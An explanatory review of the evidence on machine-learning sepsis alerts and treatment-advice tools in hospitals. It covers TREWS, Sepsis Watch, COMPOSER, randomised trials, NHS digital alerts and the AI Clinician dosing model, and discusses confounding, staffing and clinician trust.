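The adoption study covers 469,419 encounters from April 2018 to March 2020. The researchers applied their sepsis criteria to the records afterwards and found that 9,805 encounters (2.1%) involved sepsis. TREWS flagged 31,591 encounters, including 8,033 of the sepsis cases, which gives a sensitivity of 82% and a PPV of about 25%. The sensitivity includes patients clinicians had already begun to treat.

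Clinicians recorded a judgement for 28,243 of the flagged encounters. They did so for 73% of all flags within three hours and 53% within one. They confirmed sepsis in 10,644 of the evaluated encounters (38%). Henry and colleagues compare this with a positive predictive value of 2.4% for the Epic model, but the two figures are measured differently, in ways that favour TREWS. The 38% is the share of evaluated patients whom clinicians believed to have sepsis, whereas the 2.4% is the share of all alerts that were followed by the onset of sepsis within a day.

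Clinicians' judgments matched the researchers' criteria fairly loosely. Clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated on patients who met the criteria, but only 5,388 of the 10,644 patients they confirmed met the criteria. Clinicians may have accepted false alarms too readily for some of the other patients, and some may have had sepsis that the criteria missed. These cases can't be told apart from the data, and the researchers say they could not measure whether the alerts led to unnecessary antibiotics.

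### Which alerts clinicians answered, and which they dismissed

Henry and colleagues examined what influenced clinicians' responses to alerts for 3,775 sepsis patients who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics in the day after it. Clinicians evaluated 80% of these alerts within three hours. The response depended most on who received the alert. Emergency department clinicians were 22% more likely than others to respond in time, and so were clinicians who had evaluated another TREWS alert in the past 30 days. The patient's condition made almost no difference, though clinicians were slightly more likely to respond for patients over 70.

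The effect of recent use may reflect people coming to trust a tool by working with it, but it could also appear if some clinicians like new software and answer every alert. Emergency staff see more alerts and spend more time in the electronic record, so their higher response rate may have little to do with trust.

The study also has some direct evidence on alert fatigue. When a unit had received more alerts than usual in the past 24 hours, clinicians were 6% less likely to evaluate the next one in time. This effect was small, but it remained after adjustment for new admissions and time of day. It concerns alerts in general, so it doesn't show that false alerts in particular caused fatigue. Fatigue may also be hard to detect in units with few alerts per day.

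Clinicians who answered an alert did not always agree with it. Among 2,463 sepsis patients whose alerts clinicians evaluated in time and who later received a substantial course of antibiotics, clinicians dismissed 712 alerts (29%). They were 46% more likely to dismiss alerts for patients who were severely ill in general, and 28% more likely for those who had at most one of three typical signs: a raised lactate, an abnormal white cell count and an abnormal temperature. They were 31% less likely to dismiss alerts for patients over 70. Clinicians also dismissed more alerts in the evening and at night, perhaps because dismissing an alert is quicker than completing the page.

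So clinicians tended to overrule the tool when sepsis was hard to recognise, which is when a correct alert is most useful. But not every dismissal was a mistake. Clinicians use the page to record whether the patient has sepsis now, and a patient without clear signs at two o'clock may have developed them by five. All of these patients still received antibiotics within a day.

### Earlier antibiotics and fewer deaths

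Patients whose alerts clinicians evaluated within three hours had their first antibiotic order a median of 1.12 hours sooner than the rest, after adjustment for differences between patients. When clinicians also confirmed sepsis within that time, the gap was 1.85 hours. People usually quote the larger figure, but part of it is almost true by definition, because doctors normally order antibiotics after confirming sepsis and not after dismissing an alert.

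The companion study looked at deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Clinicians confirmed 4,220 of these alerts within three hours. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that in-hospital mortality was 18.7% lower, in relative terms, among these patients than among the other 2,657. The patients with promptly confirmed alerts also had less organ failure and left hospital sooner.

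Nobody assigned patients to have the alert or go without it, although the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls this study a trial. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, and the clinicians' behaviour determined which group each patient was in.

Suppose TREWS flags two patients at two o'clock. Anna has a fever and low blood pressure, and her doctor ordered blood cultures an hour ago. The doctor confirms the alert at once and starts the antibiotics Anna would have received anyway. Ben is confused but has no fever, the department is full, and his doctor doesn't get to the alert until six. If Anna lives and Ben dies, the study counts a survivor in the group with prompt confirmation and a death in the group without it. The difference may come entirely from Ben's vague symptoms and the crowded department.

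### The coin-flip alert

Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, showed how serious this problem could be by simulating a worthless, random alert. They took the records of emergency patients with sepsis from two US hospital systems and simulated repeated coin flips for each patient, starting at triage. The alert fired at the first head. They then put 60% of the patients who already had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L into a study group, and everyone else, including patients without a lactate result, into a control group.

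In one hospital system, 3.3% of the study group and 6.4% of the control group died; in the other, 3.6% and 5.1% did. The study groups also received antibiotics earlier. The difference in deaths remained after adjusting for age, chronic illness, lactate level and severity of organ failure, but disappeared after adjusting for whether anyone had measured lactate. Doctors often order a lactate test because they suspect sepsis, so grouping patients by lactate result also groups them by how early a doctor suspected it.

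The TREWS researchers answered a month later. Adams, Henry and Saria (2022), in *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’*, objected that the simulation had simply assumed a very strong link between earlier suspicion and prompt confirmation. In the simulation, every patient in the study group had a lactate result before the alert. The real groups were much more alike:

| Ordered in the 24 hours before the alert | Confirmed within 3 hours | Not confirmed within 3 hours |
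|---|---|---|
| Lactate test | 74% | 65% |
| Blood culture | 70% | 51% |
| Fluids | 56% | 48% |

They then repeated the mortality analysis, adding these orders and their timing, the time of day, and the numbers of new admissions and alerts. Mortality was still 2.7 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.5), a relative reduction of 15%. That works out at a death rate of about 15% instead of 18%.

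The reply deals well with the coin-flip model, which was never a realistic account of how doctors behave, but it is less convincing on the underlying problem. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure a doctor's suspicion directly. A blood culture order shows that a doctor thought of infection, but not how likely the doctor thought it was. The table also shows that most of the promptly confirmed patients were already under investigation when the alert appeared. The estimated benefit shrank when the researchers added rough measures of suspicion, so it might shrink further with better ones.

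Both sides have commercial interests. Suchi Saria founded Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS, and two of the critics co-founded a startup called Healcisio.

Even a perfect adjustment would estimate only the benefit of answering an alert promptly, not the benefit of having TREWS. To estimate the benefit of having TREWS, researchers would need similar patients in wards or hospitals without the alert, ideally assigned at random. The original mortality paper called for large randomised trials. Such trials are feasible but rare. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts had measured effects on real care. One was a randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of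 arrival, against about 60% with usual care.

### Trust without understanding the model

The interview study helps explain why clinicians used TREWS. Between October 2018 and April 2019, Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital, all of whom had worked with the system for at least six months.

Few of the clinicians knew how TREWS worked. Most said it was more sophisticated than the old alert but could not say how, and some believed that, like the old alert, it checked measurements against fixed limits. Not knowing did not bother them much. They did not think that knowing the model's logic in a particular case would change their decisions, and they had little time to explore features such as the starred measurements.

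The clinicians had learned what to expect from TREWS by watching it with different kinds of patients. They also relied on recommendations from colleagues or heads of department, or on what they had seen of the developers' testing. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled the physician's own. Several valued being able to question the developers and have the tool adjusted to their unit.

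The interviewees thought of TREWS as a partner that drew their attention to a patient, while they made the diagnosis themselves. Some called it a "second pair of eyes". They said it helped them decide whom to see next, keep track of treatments with deadlines and coordinate with colleagues. This help is useful even when the doctor has already recognised sepsis. If they disagreed with an alert, they followed their own judgement.

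All this is evidence that the clinicians trusted TREWS, but it doesn't show that their trust was calibrated, because the interviewers did not check whether clinicians relied on the tool more in cases where it was more accurate. The sample was also small and limited to regular users who agreed to be interviewed. Colleagues who ignored the tool might have given a different account.

False alarms evidently did not stop clinicians from trusting TREWS. Albert Wu, one of the researchers, argues in the American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that earlier systems lost clinicians' confidence because they were wrong much more often than right. TREWS was also wrong more often than right, by the clinicians' own judgements. They may have trusted it because it was clearly better than the alert it replaced, and because a false alarm required only a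 glance at an icon and a click.

### Over-reliance and alerts that come too early

Several interviewees worried that colleagues would depend on such tools and lose their clinical skills. One had already seen this happen and said that many people would let a tool tell them what to do and "stop assessing". Others feared that regulators would use the software to standardise care, so that a doctor who disagreed with an alert would have to treat the patient anyway.

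Clinicians thought the tool helped least when the diagnosis depended on what they could see at the bedside. An emergency physician said the system "can't help you with what it can't see." A patient might look grey and breathe with effort well before anyone enters a measurement that reflects it.

Alerts that came before any symptoms were also a problem, because doctors had no way to check them. Clinicians said they might be persuaded to act on such an alert by evidence from trials, or by the experience of dismissing one and later finding that the patient had sepsis. After feedback from staff, the developers instead changed TREWS to alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction.

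Waiting until an organ is failing probably made the alerts easier to believe, but it also means they give less warning, since a doctor may well have noticed and ordered tests by then. The delay also makes the alerts' benefit harder to measure. Nemati and colleagues argued that it tied the alerts more closely to care already under way. A hospital that wants earlier warnings would have to find another way to make them credible, and the interviews suggest that a more accurate model alone would not be enough.

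### The commercial version and its FDA clearance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device on 30 April 2026, nearly 14 months after receiving the application, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* identifies the device as the commercial version of TREWS. This kind of clearance means the FDA considers a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and it does not require proof that patients do better.

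The device shows a "Sepsis Risk High" flag in the records of adult emergency department patients and inpatients to help clinicians detect sepsis or predict it within 24 hours. Clinicians should use it alongside their own assessment and laboratory data, never as the sole basis for a decision. The company has not validated it for children, maternity patients, people who had surgery in the past 90 minutes or trauma patients who are not yet stable.

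The comparison device was Sepsis ImmunoScore, which makes one prediction for each patient whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis. Bayesian Health's product monitors all patients continuously, so a far smaller share of them have sepsis.

Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026) reproduces the manufacturer's summary of its evidence. The main study used past records of 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. Software first identified the patients who clearly did not have sepsis, and physicians then judged the rest. Of 233 encounters with sepsis, the device flagged 185 (79.4%) within 24 hours of onset. Of 7,499 without sepsis, it left 6,715 (89.5%) unflagged. The manufacturer had aimed to show with 95% confidence that both figures exceeded 80%. It missed this target for sepsis cases, where the confidence interval ran from 74.2% to 84.6%. The FDA cleared the device on the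 evidence as a whole, including the accuracy of individual flags.

That accuracy was low in absolute terms. Of the device's 1,895 flags, 221 (11.7%) were correct, so there were between seven and eight false flags for each correct one. About one in five flagged patient encounters involved sepsis. A flag counted as correct even if it appeared up to 24 hours after sepsis began, so the study measures detection around the time of onset and does not show how much warning clinicians would get.

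The summary has one short paragraph on human factors. The company followed the FDA's guidance and two usability standards to test whether users could understand the device and carry out its critical tasks, and concluded that it was safe and effective for its intended users and settings. The paragraph does not give the number of participants, their tasks or their errors. The accuracy study used past records, so it also provides no evidence on how clinicians respond to the flags.

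The company and its customers make larger claims. CIDRAP repeats the claim that the system flags sepsis up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects it, twice the period in the cleared indication. James Leo of MemorialCare, a health system that uses the product, says in MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* that 90% of its emergency department clinicians have adopted it and that mortality is 3.6 percentage points lower when clinicians engage with a flag. The mortality figure has the same weakness as the 2022 mortality result. Saria told MedCity News that clearance was "only the floor" and that a tool has to change what clinicians do before it can improve outcomes.

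## Who receives the alert: Sepsis Watch and other staffed response systems

TREWS shows its alerts to the doctors and nurses treating the patient. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, a nurse from outside the emergency department watches a dashboard called Sepsis Watch, reviews the patients it flags and calls the emergency physician about them.

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that Duke's previous alerts for deteriorating patients had caused a lot of alarm fatigue without improving outcomes. The designers doubted that staff who were already tired of alerts should receive new ones, so they chose the nurses of the rapid response team to receive the Sepsis Watch alerts. The system went live on 5 November 2018.

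### From the card to the telephone call

Once an hour, a deep-learning model estimates each emergency patient's risk of meeting the hospital's sepsis criteria within the next four hours. A separate program checks every five minutes whether the patient already meets them. The nurse sees each patient on a tablet as a card, coloured black if the patient meets the criteria and red, orange or yellow for high, medium or low risk.

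Suppose a red card appears for a woman with a cough. The nurse reads the patient's history, vital signs, laboratory results and emergency staff's notes, then calls the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of her care. If the physician agrees that the patient probably has sepsis, the nurse moves her card to a treatment list. If the physician is unsure, the card goes to a monitoring list. The treatment list tracks the sepsis bundle, a set of tests and treatments, some due within three hours and others within six. If someone has ordered antibiotics but nobody has given them, the nurse calls the bedside nurse.

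The developers set the alert threshold to suit one nurse's capacity, aiming for at most four high-risk alerts an hour. The department has about 200 visits a day. On average, about 14 patients a day met the sepsis criteria and another 7 were at high risk, so the nurse had to look closely at roughly one patient in ten. The first version of the dashboard let nurses hide a patient for 12 hours. The developers removed this option, which avoids the problem of muted alerts described earlier.

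The physician gets a call from a nurse instead of a pop-up. The nurse can add context to a weak alert, group several patients into one call and track the later steps of care. Tracking those steps may matter most. In the six months before launch, 90% of the department's sepsis patients had blood cultures within three hours, but only 62% had antibiotics and 51% had cultures, antibiotics and a lactate test. Much of the problem was therefore unfinished treatment, which a more accurate prediction would not fix but a nurse with a checklist can help with.

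### The work of persuading colleagues

For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians a few months after the launch. Four of the 15 had helped develop Sepsis Watch, which may have made the accounts more favourable.

The nurses had rarely dealt with the emergency physicians before, and the first calls were difficult. Some physicians asked who was calling and whether the call was about a lawsuit. They feared a malpractice claim if they decided not to treat a flagged patient who then developed sepsis.

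The nurses found their own ways to make the calls go better. They avoided calling during shift changes and grouped patients by area of the department. Some asked whether it was a good time to talk. One nurse would mention the tests and drugs the physician had already ordered, to show that this was not a "cold call".

The nurses had to alert physicians but had no authority over treatment. If a physician was not worried about sepsis, one nurse said, "I don't try to argue with them", because the physician had seen the patient and the nurse had seen only a screen. Another thought that physicians who did not know the nurse calling would react badly to being urged to give antibiotics. Physicians also asked why the model rated a patient as high risk, but the nurses could not tell them because the software does not show the reasons.

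The arrangement could also use up some of the warning time. A physician might be unreachable for an hour or two during a resuscitation. Some nurses felt uneasy about calling with little information, so they waited for more results, although the model already predicted well in the first hour of a visit.

Little of this work appeared in the hospital's weekly reports, which covered the number of patients on the lists, how long they stayed on the first one, and how many received each part of the bundle in time. They left out calls, failed attempts to reach someone and disagreements. Duke estimated that bringing Sepsis Watch into routine use took about 8,000 hours of staff time, excluding trainees. In the last four weeks before launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week on building relationships between the two groups. A hospital that bought the same software and budgeted only for someone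 to watch a screen would probably need more staff time than it expected.

The nurses also took pride in the job and liked the detective work, and one preferred it to turning and cleaning patients on the unit. But they did it alongside other duties across the hospital, and one suggested that only nurses who wanted the role should have it.

### Why physicians trusted it less

The nurses thought Sepsis Watch was more accurate than the warning score they had used before. The physicians were less convinced. One had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them, and said many false alarms were caused by flare-ups of chronic lung disease. Another said that ordering blood cultures reliably brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. This complaint is plausible because the developers deliberately included clinicians' actions, such as lactate tests and antibiotics,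 among the model's inputs. The Epic model's dependence on such orders caused the same problem.

The two groups also saw different evidence. The nurses looked at every flagged patient, received reports on the programme's results and sometimes met the same patients later in intensive care. Physicians knew the system mainly through its calls, many about patients already under investigation. Several physicians asked to hear about cases they had missed and the model had caught, which would have given them a fairer basis for judging it.

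Physicians said they were less likely to ignore a person than a pop-up, but one described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow". After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring a call when the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or had already started treatment. Some physicians thought the tool would be more useful to trainees or to hospitals with less sepsis experience. Even physicians who doubted an alert said they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. One reported being more vigilant just from expecting the nurses to call.

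### The model at another health system

*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the Sepsis Watch model on records of 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 at the four sites. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV over all thresholds, was between 0.18 and 0.25. The model ranked patients well in a new setting, but as with the other tools, most of its flags would probably be false at a sensitivity high enough to be useful.

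This result concerns only the model, since Summa's records cannot show whether its nurses would have made the calls or its physicians would have listened. Duke planned a before-and-after study of bundle completion and deaths, but as of January 2024 a group working on a competing model knew of no published results on patient outcomes.

### Five other arrangements

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied COMPOSER, a deep-learning model, in two San Diego emergency departments. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine studies of tools in live use, including two randomised trials of sepsis alerts and a remote monitoring programme at 19 US hospitals. *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* (Rutgers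 Health) describes automatic calls to rapid response teams at 11 New Jersey hospitals. The remote monitoring programme and the automatic calls are for any kind of deterioration, not only sepsis.

| Arrangement | Who receives the alert | What follows | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER, San Diego | Emergency nurse | The nurse picks a response and can message the doctor | Before and after; 6,217 sepsis patients | 9.5% died, against a predicted 11.4% |
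| Flag plus pharmacist, US | Emergency clinicians and a pharmacist | Both can act at the same time | Randomised by patient; 598 sepsis patients | Antibiotics after 2.3 hours, against 3.0 |
| Shared screen, Thailand | All emergency staff | Staff treat if they agree | Randomised by shift; 574 sepsis patients | 68% had antibiotics within an hour, against 60% |
| Remote monitoring, US | Nurses at a distance | They review the case and alert the local rapid response team | Staggered launch; 43,949 hospital stays with an alert | Risk of death within 30 days 16% lower |
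| Automatic calls, New Jersey | Rapid response team | The team assesses the patient | Before and after; 23,132 high-risk patients | 18.6% died, against 23.1% |

### COMPOSER: the bedside nurse and the unfamiliar patient

In San Diego, the alert appears when a nurse opens the chart of a patient at risk, and it lists the main factors behind the model's prediction. The nurse can answer that no infection is suspected, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that they will notify the doctor immediately. Boussina and colleagues chose nurses because they open charts often, whereas an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and would see the alert only after opening that patient's chart. The two departments had about 235 alerts a month, or fewer than two per nurse. Nurses left 6% unanswered, and in more than half of cases said they would notify the doctor.

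COMPOSER also gives no risk score when a patient's data differ too much from the cases used to build the model. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* that it labels such cases indeterminate. The cause may be, for example, a typing error, missing results or a kind of patient not included in the original cases. Boussina and colleagues put the resulting drop in false alarms at 75%. At the chosen threshold, the model's sensitivity in earlier tests was 80% and its PPV 20%.

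Withholding a prediction for indeterminate patients is sensible, but it can mislead staff if the display doesn't show it. COMPOSER's alert appears only when a score passes the threshold, so an indeterminate patient presumably looks the same to the nurse as a low-risk one. Staff could then take the absence of an alert as reassurance, even though the model never assessed the patient.

The effect on deaths is less certain than the published estimate makes it appear. In the two years before the launch, 10.3% of sepsis patients died, and in the five months after it 9.5% did, a fall of 0.8 percentage points. The published benefit of 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) compares the later figure with a statistical forecast. The forecast adjusted for the season, the patients' illnesses and how busy the departments were, and predicted that the death rate would rise to 11.4%. More than half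 of the estimated benefit therefore comes from a predicted rise that did not happen. The forecast may well be right, since the later period ran from December to April and sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter, but there was no comparison hospital to test it.

Boussina and colleagues suggest that the alert worked by getting nurses to notify doctors. When nurses answered that they would notify the doctor, patients received antibiotics about 20 hours sooner than when nurses left the alert unanswered, after adjustment for age, illness and other factors. But patients also received antibiotics about 19 hours sooner when nurses answered that treatment or tests were already under way, which a new message to the doctor can't explain. The nurse's answer probably depended on how obvious the sepsis was, a problem that also affects the TREWS results.

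### What the randomised trials tested

Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran the pharmacist trial at a single US hospital. The alert flagged the patient's record without interrupting the emergency clinicians and automatically messaged a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner than those receiving standard care, and spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Taj and colleagues rate the trial at low risk of bias.

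Boussina and colleagues note that the trial used Epic's model. Given the date, it was probably the first version, which performed poorly in Michigan. A weak model may therefore still help if the alert reaches someone who can speed up the next step. But the trial cannot show how much the pharmacist added, because no group received the flag without the message.

In the Thai trial by Kijpaisalratana and colleagues (2024), the control group also had an alert, based on conventional rules, so the comparison comes closer to testing the machine-learning model itself. With the machine-learning alert, 94.5% of patients had antibiotics within three hours, compared with 89% with the rule-based alert. The median time to antibiotics was 46 minutes with the machine-learning alert and 50 minutes with the rule-based one. Taj and colleagues have some concerns about bias because staff knew which alert was in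 use on their shift and the groups ended up unequal in size (256 and 318).

An earlier trial, by Shimabukuro and colleagues (2017), found fewer deaths and shorter stays with the InSight algorithm, but included only 142 patients. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* (van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues, 2023), a review of tools in live use, describes a later study of InSight that found poor accuracy in practice and no significant fall in deaths.

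### Calling the rapid response team automatically

At RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, the Epic Deterioration Index recalculates each inpatient's risk every 15 minutes. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a committee set up to test the tool decided to send its alerts to the rapid response team rather than the attending physician or bedside nurse. When a patient reaches the highest risk category, the software notifies the team directly, so nobody has to decide whether the patient is ill enough to justify a call. The team went from attending 25% of high-risk stays to 38%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

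After adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 18% lower than before. The raw figures give a reduction of about 24%, so some of the difference probably came from changes in the mix of patients. The hospitals had also trained staff and added alerts to the record, and the researchers think all these measures contributed. One of them, Stephen O'Mahony, told Rutgers Health that the benefit came from "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself.

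Another study of the same index has a stronger design. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* covers 9,938 patients at one academic hospital, where an alert prompted nurses and physicians to follow a joint procedure. The researchers compared patients whose scores were just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike, except that only the first triggered the alert. The risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert. This is good evidence that the alert and the procedure together helped patients near the threshold. The two studies measured success differently, since a rapid response call was a bad outcome here, whereas the New Jersey programme was meant to increase such calls.

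The remote monitoring programme that Escobar and colleagues reported in 2020, which covered 19 hospitals, is the most similar of the five to Sepsis Watch because nurses screen the alerts before bedside staff hear of them. The comparison group was patients who reached the same alert threshold at hospitals where the programme had not yet started. This rules out general improvements over time as an explanation for any difference in outcomes, although the hospitals that started first may have been better staffed.

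Duke uses a different system for deteriorating ward patients. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation describes software that automatically sends a page when a patient's risk passes a threshold, then silences further notifications about that patient for six hours. This saves the screening nurse's time but brings back the fixed mute period that Sepsis Watch had dropped.

### Nurses and doctors at Penn

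The split between nurses and doctors at Duke has also appeared at other hospitals. A review by van der Vegt and colleagues lists the two groups' different views of an alert's role and value as one of the barriers to adopting sepsis algorithms. The review includes work by Ginestra and colleagues (2019), who surveyed nurses and prescribers at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) about alerts from the hospital's machine-learning warning system. Sandhu and colleagues cite that survey as one of two studies suggesting that clinicians find alerts less useful when the alerts often concern patients who look stable.

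For *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022), Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues later interviewed six nurses and nine prescribers at Penn. Their comments suggest that opinions differ because alerts don't give every clinician new information. One nurse had found an earlier alert helpful because it picked up trends too slight for nurses to notice, although it went off too often. A prescriber who already had a treatment plan would dismiss a sepsis pop-up "just to get it off the screen".

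Some interviewees nevertheless thought alerts were less useful to nurses, who can't order treatment. A nurse who believes an alert still has to find and convince a prescriber, a task Duke turned into a defined role.

### Digital sepsis alerts in English hospitals

Lazzarino, Borek and colleagues (2024), in *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts*, interviewed 22 nurses and senior doctors at three NHS trusts, the organisations that run English hospitals, and observed staff at two of them. One trust's alerts used NEWS2, a points score based mainly on vital signs, and the other two trusts' alerts used sets of rules. None used machine learning, but the staff's views were much like those at Johns Hopkins and Duke. They saw the alert as one "piece of the puzzle" rather than a diagnosis, and they disliked pop-ups.

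Staff thought the alerts helped junior colleagues most, by giving them grounds to ask for help. No junior doctors took part in the interviews, so this is their seniors' opinion. Some staff also feared that inexperienced nurses would focus on the number and neglect basic nursing skills. One emergency consultant thought the main benefit was an overview of the whole department, since nobody can watch 60 patients in person.

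The second and third trusts had the same records software, which staff at both found awkward, but the alerts seemed to work better at the third. The third trust had a nurse-led outreach team on call day and night, had cut the number of pop-ups and had held weekly meetings to improve the alert. The second had a sepsis team of two fairly new nurses who worked office hours and sometimes felt that colleagues saw them as interfering. Its emergency staff could not always respond to alerts in time. The first trust also had a round-the-clock team, and its staff acted on a simple coloured icon, though some thought it led to unnecessary referrals. This pattern is consistent with the outreach teams having made the difference, but three trusts are too few to prove it.

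One consultant also said that busy staff often treat patients first and record it later. The electronic record might show antibiotics prescribed at 13:30 and given at 13:31, although the nursing notes suggest the patient had them about an hour earlier. Studies of time to antibiotics usually rely on such records, so an alert that only made staff document treatment sooner would appear to make them treat patients sooner.

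### Crediting the model or the staff

Taj and colleagues conclude that the benefit of these tools seems to depend as much on who receives the alert and what that person does as on the accuracy of the model. Most of the evidence for this is indirect. Both San Diego hospitals used the same model, COMPOSER, but deaths fell significantly at only one. At Duke, the nurse had to consider 21 patients on an average day. About 14 of them already met fixed criteria that a simple program can check, and the deep-learning model added only the other seven.

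The Epic Deterioration Index is not especially accurate either. It did poorly in a comparison of early warning tools covered in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic deterioration index falls short*, although it did better than simple scores in a study at Vanderbilt University. The hospitals in New Jersey still reported a large fall in deaths after they connected the index to their rapid response teams.

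Good staffing and a high response rate do not guarantee a benefit. Van der Vegt and colleagues describe a sepsis alert at the Mayo Clinic that clinicians responded to 77–84% of the time. Patients received more complete treatment, but deaths did not fall significantly, and the algorithm's specificity dropped from 96% to 80% in use.

The model and the staff also depend on each other. One nurse with other duties can't review 200 emergency patients a day but can review 20, so the Sepsis Watch role needs a way to choose which 20. If the model were more accurate, the nurse would make fewer pointless calls and physicians would have more reason to listen to them.

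To separate the two contributions, a hospital would have to vary one and hold the other constant. For example, it could give its response nurses the model's list on some shifts and a list based on an ordinary warning score on others. The Thai trial came closest to this design, and the better alert sped up treatment only modestly.

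## Advice on diagnosing and treating sepsis: explanations, disagreement and trust

A sepsis alert draws attention to a patient and leaves the diagnosis and treatment to the staff. Some newer tools also advise on those decisions, for example by recommending a drug dose or the next laboratory test. A doctor who doubts an alert can examine the patient and order tests. Advice on treatment is harder to check, because what happens to the patient afterwards does not show what a different dose would have done.

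### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

The best-known tool of this kind is the AI Clinician, a research model that Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. For intensive care patients with sepsis, it recommends doses of intravenous fluids, which fill the circulation, and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Too little treatment can leave the organs short of blood, but excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm.

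*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the model from the public records of 18,143 patients. Each patient's stay is divided into four-hour steps, which a clustering algorithm sorts into 750 states by similarity of vital signs and laboratory results. In each state the model can choose among 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. It estimates from the records how well patients do in the long run after each action, counting survival as a reward and death as a penalty, and recommends the action with the highest estimate. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which software learns which series of actions leads to the most reward. It suits sepsis because survival depends on many decisions in a row.

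### Why a doctor can't check the answer

Researchers can check a model that finds cancer on scans against biopsies, but they have no such standard for a recommended dose. If a patient received a litre of fluid and died, nobody can know whether half a litre would have been better. Guidelines don't settle the question either. Usual practice is to give fluid first and add a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low, but the guidelines allow for individual differences, and some evidence favours starting vasopressors early.

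Experienced doctors also disagree with one another. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, showed 19 intensive care doctors the same simulated patients. The doctors' first choice of fluid dose differed from the group's mean by an average of 217 ml an hour.

Developers estimate a model's value from past patients, giving more weight to those whose doctors acted as the model would have. On a scale from −100 to 100, the rebuilt AI Clinician scored 83.8. Critics say that this weighting can bias the result. For example, if a model recommends very little treatment, the estimate gives more weight to patients who received very little. Those patients were mostly not very ill, and most of them survived, so the model looks good even if its advice would harm sicker patients.

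Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, as part of their safety assessment of the AI Clinician. Defining hazards makes it possible to look for harmful advice even though nobody can say which dose is best, because some doses are clearly dangerous.

### The trouble with fixed time steps

Doctors make decisions at irregular intervals. They may check an unstable patient after 20 minutes and leave a stable one until the morning. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial published in June 2026, found that training on records divided into fixed intervals, such as four hours, can produce models that work well only on that schedule. Standard tests on past records cannot detect this weakness if researchers have divided the test records in the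 same way, so a fragile model could pass and enter a clinical trial too soon. The paper recommends training methods that keep the natural intervals between decisions.

Doctors in the 2023 study had already noticed the mismatch. Several would not commit to four hours of a risky treatment, and one described giving fluid and checking its effect within an hour or two. The dose levels also puzzled them. One doctor compared the model's middle level of fluid, 75 ml over four hours, to "sprinkling water on her".

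The model may also fit poorly outside intensive care. Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) note in *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* that pivotal moments in sepsis care occur in the emergency department, but that it was unclear whether the data available there were adequate for this type of model.

### Safe and unsafe advice in a simulated ward

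Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested whether doctors would notice dangerous advice. They put 38 intensive care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a chart, a vital signs monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the doctor chose an hourly dose of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation on a screen and chose again. The doctor then said whether they would stop the recommendation if the system were about to carry it out automatically.

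The researchers wrote the recommendations, but the doctors believed they came from an AI system. Four of the six were safe. The other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky, infected heart valves and raised blood pressure.

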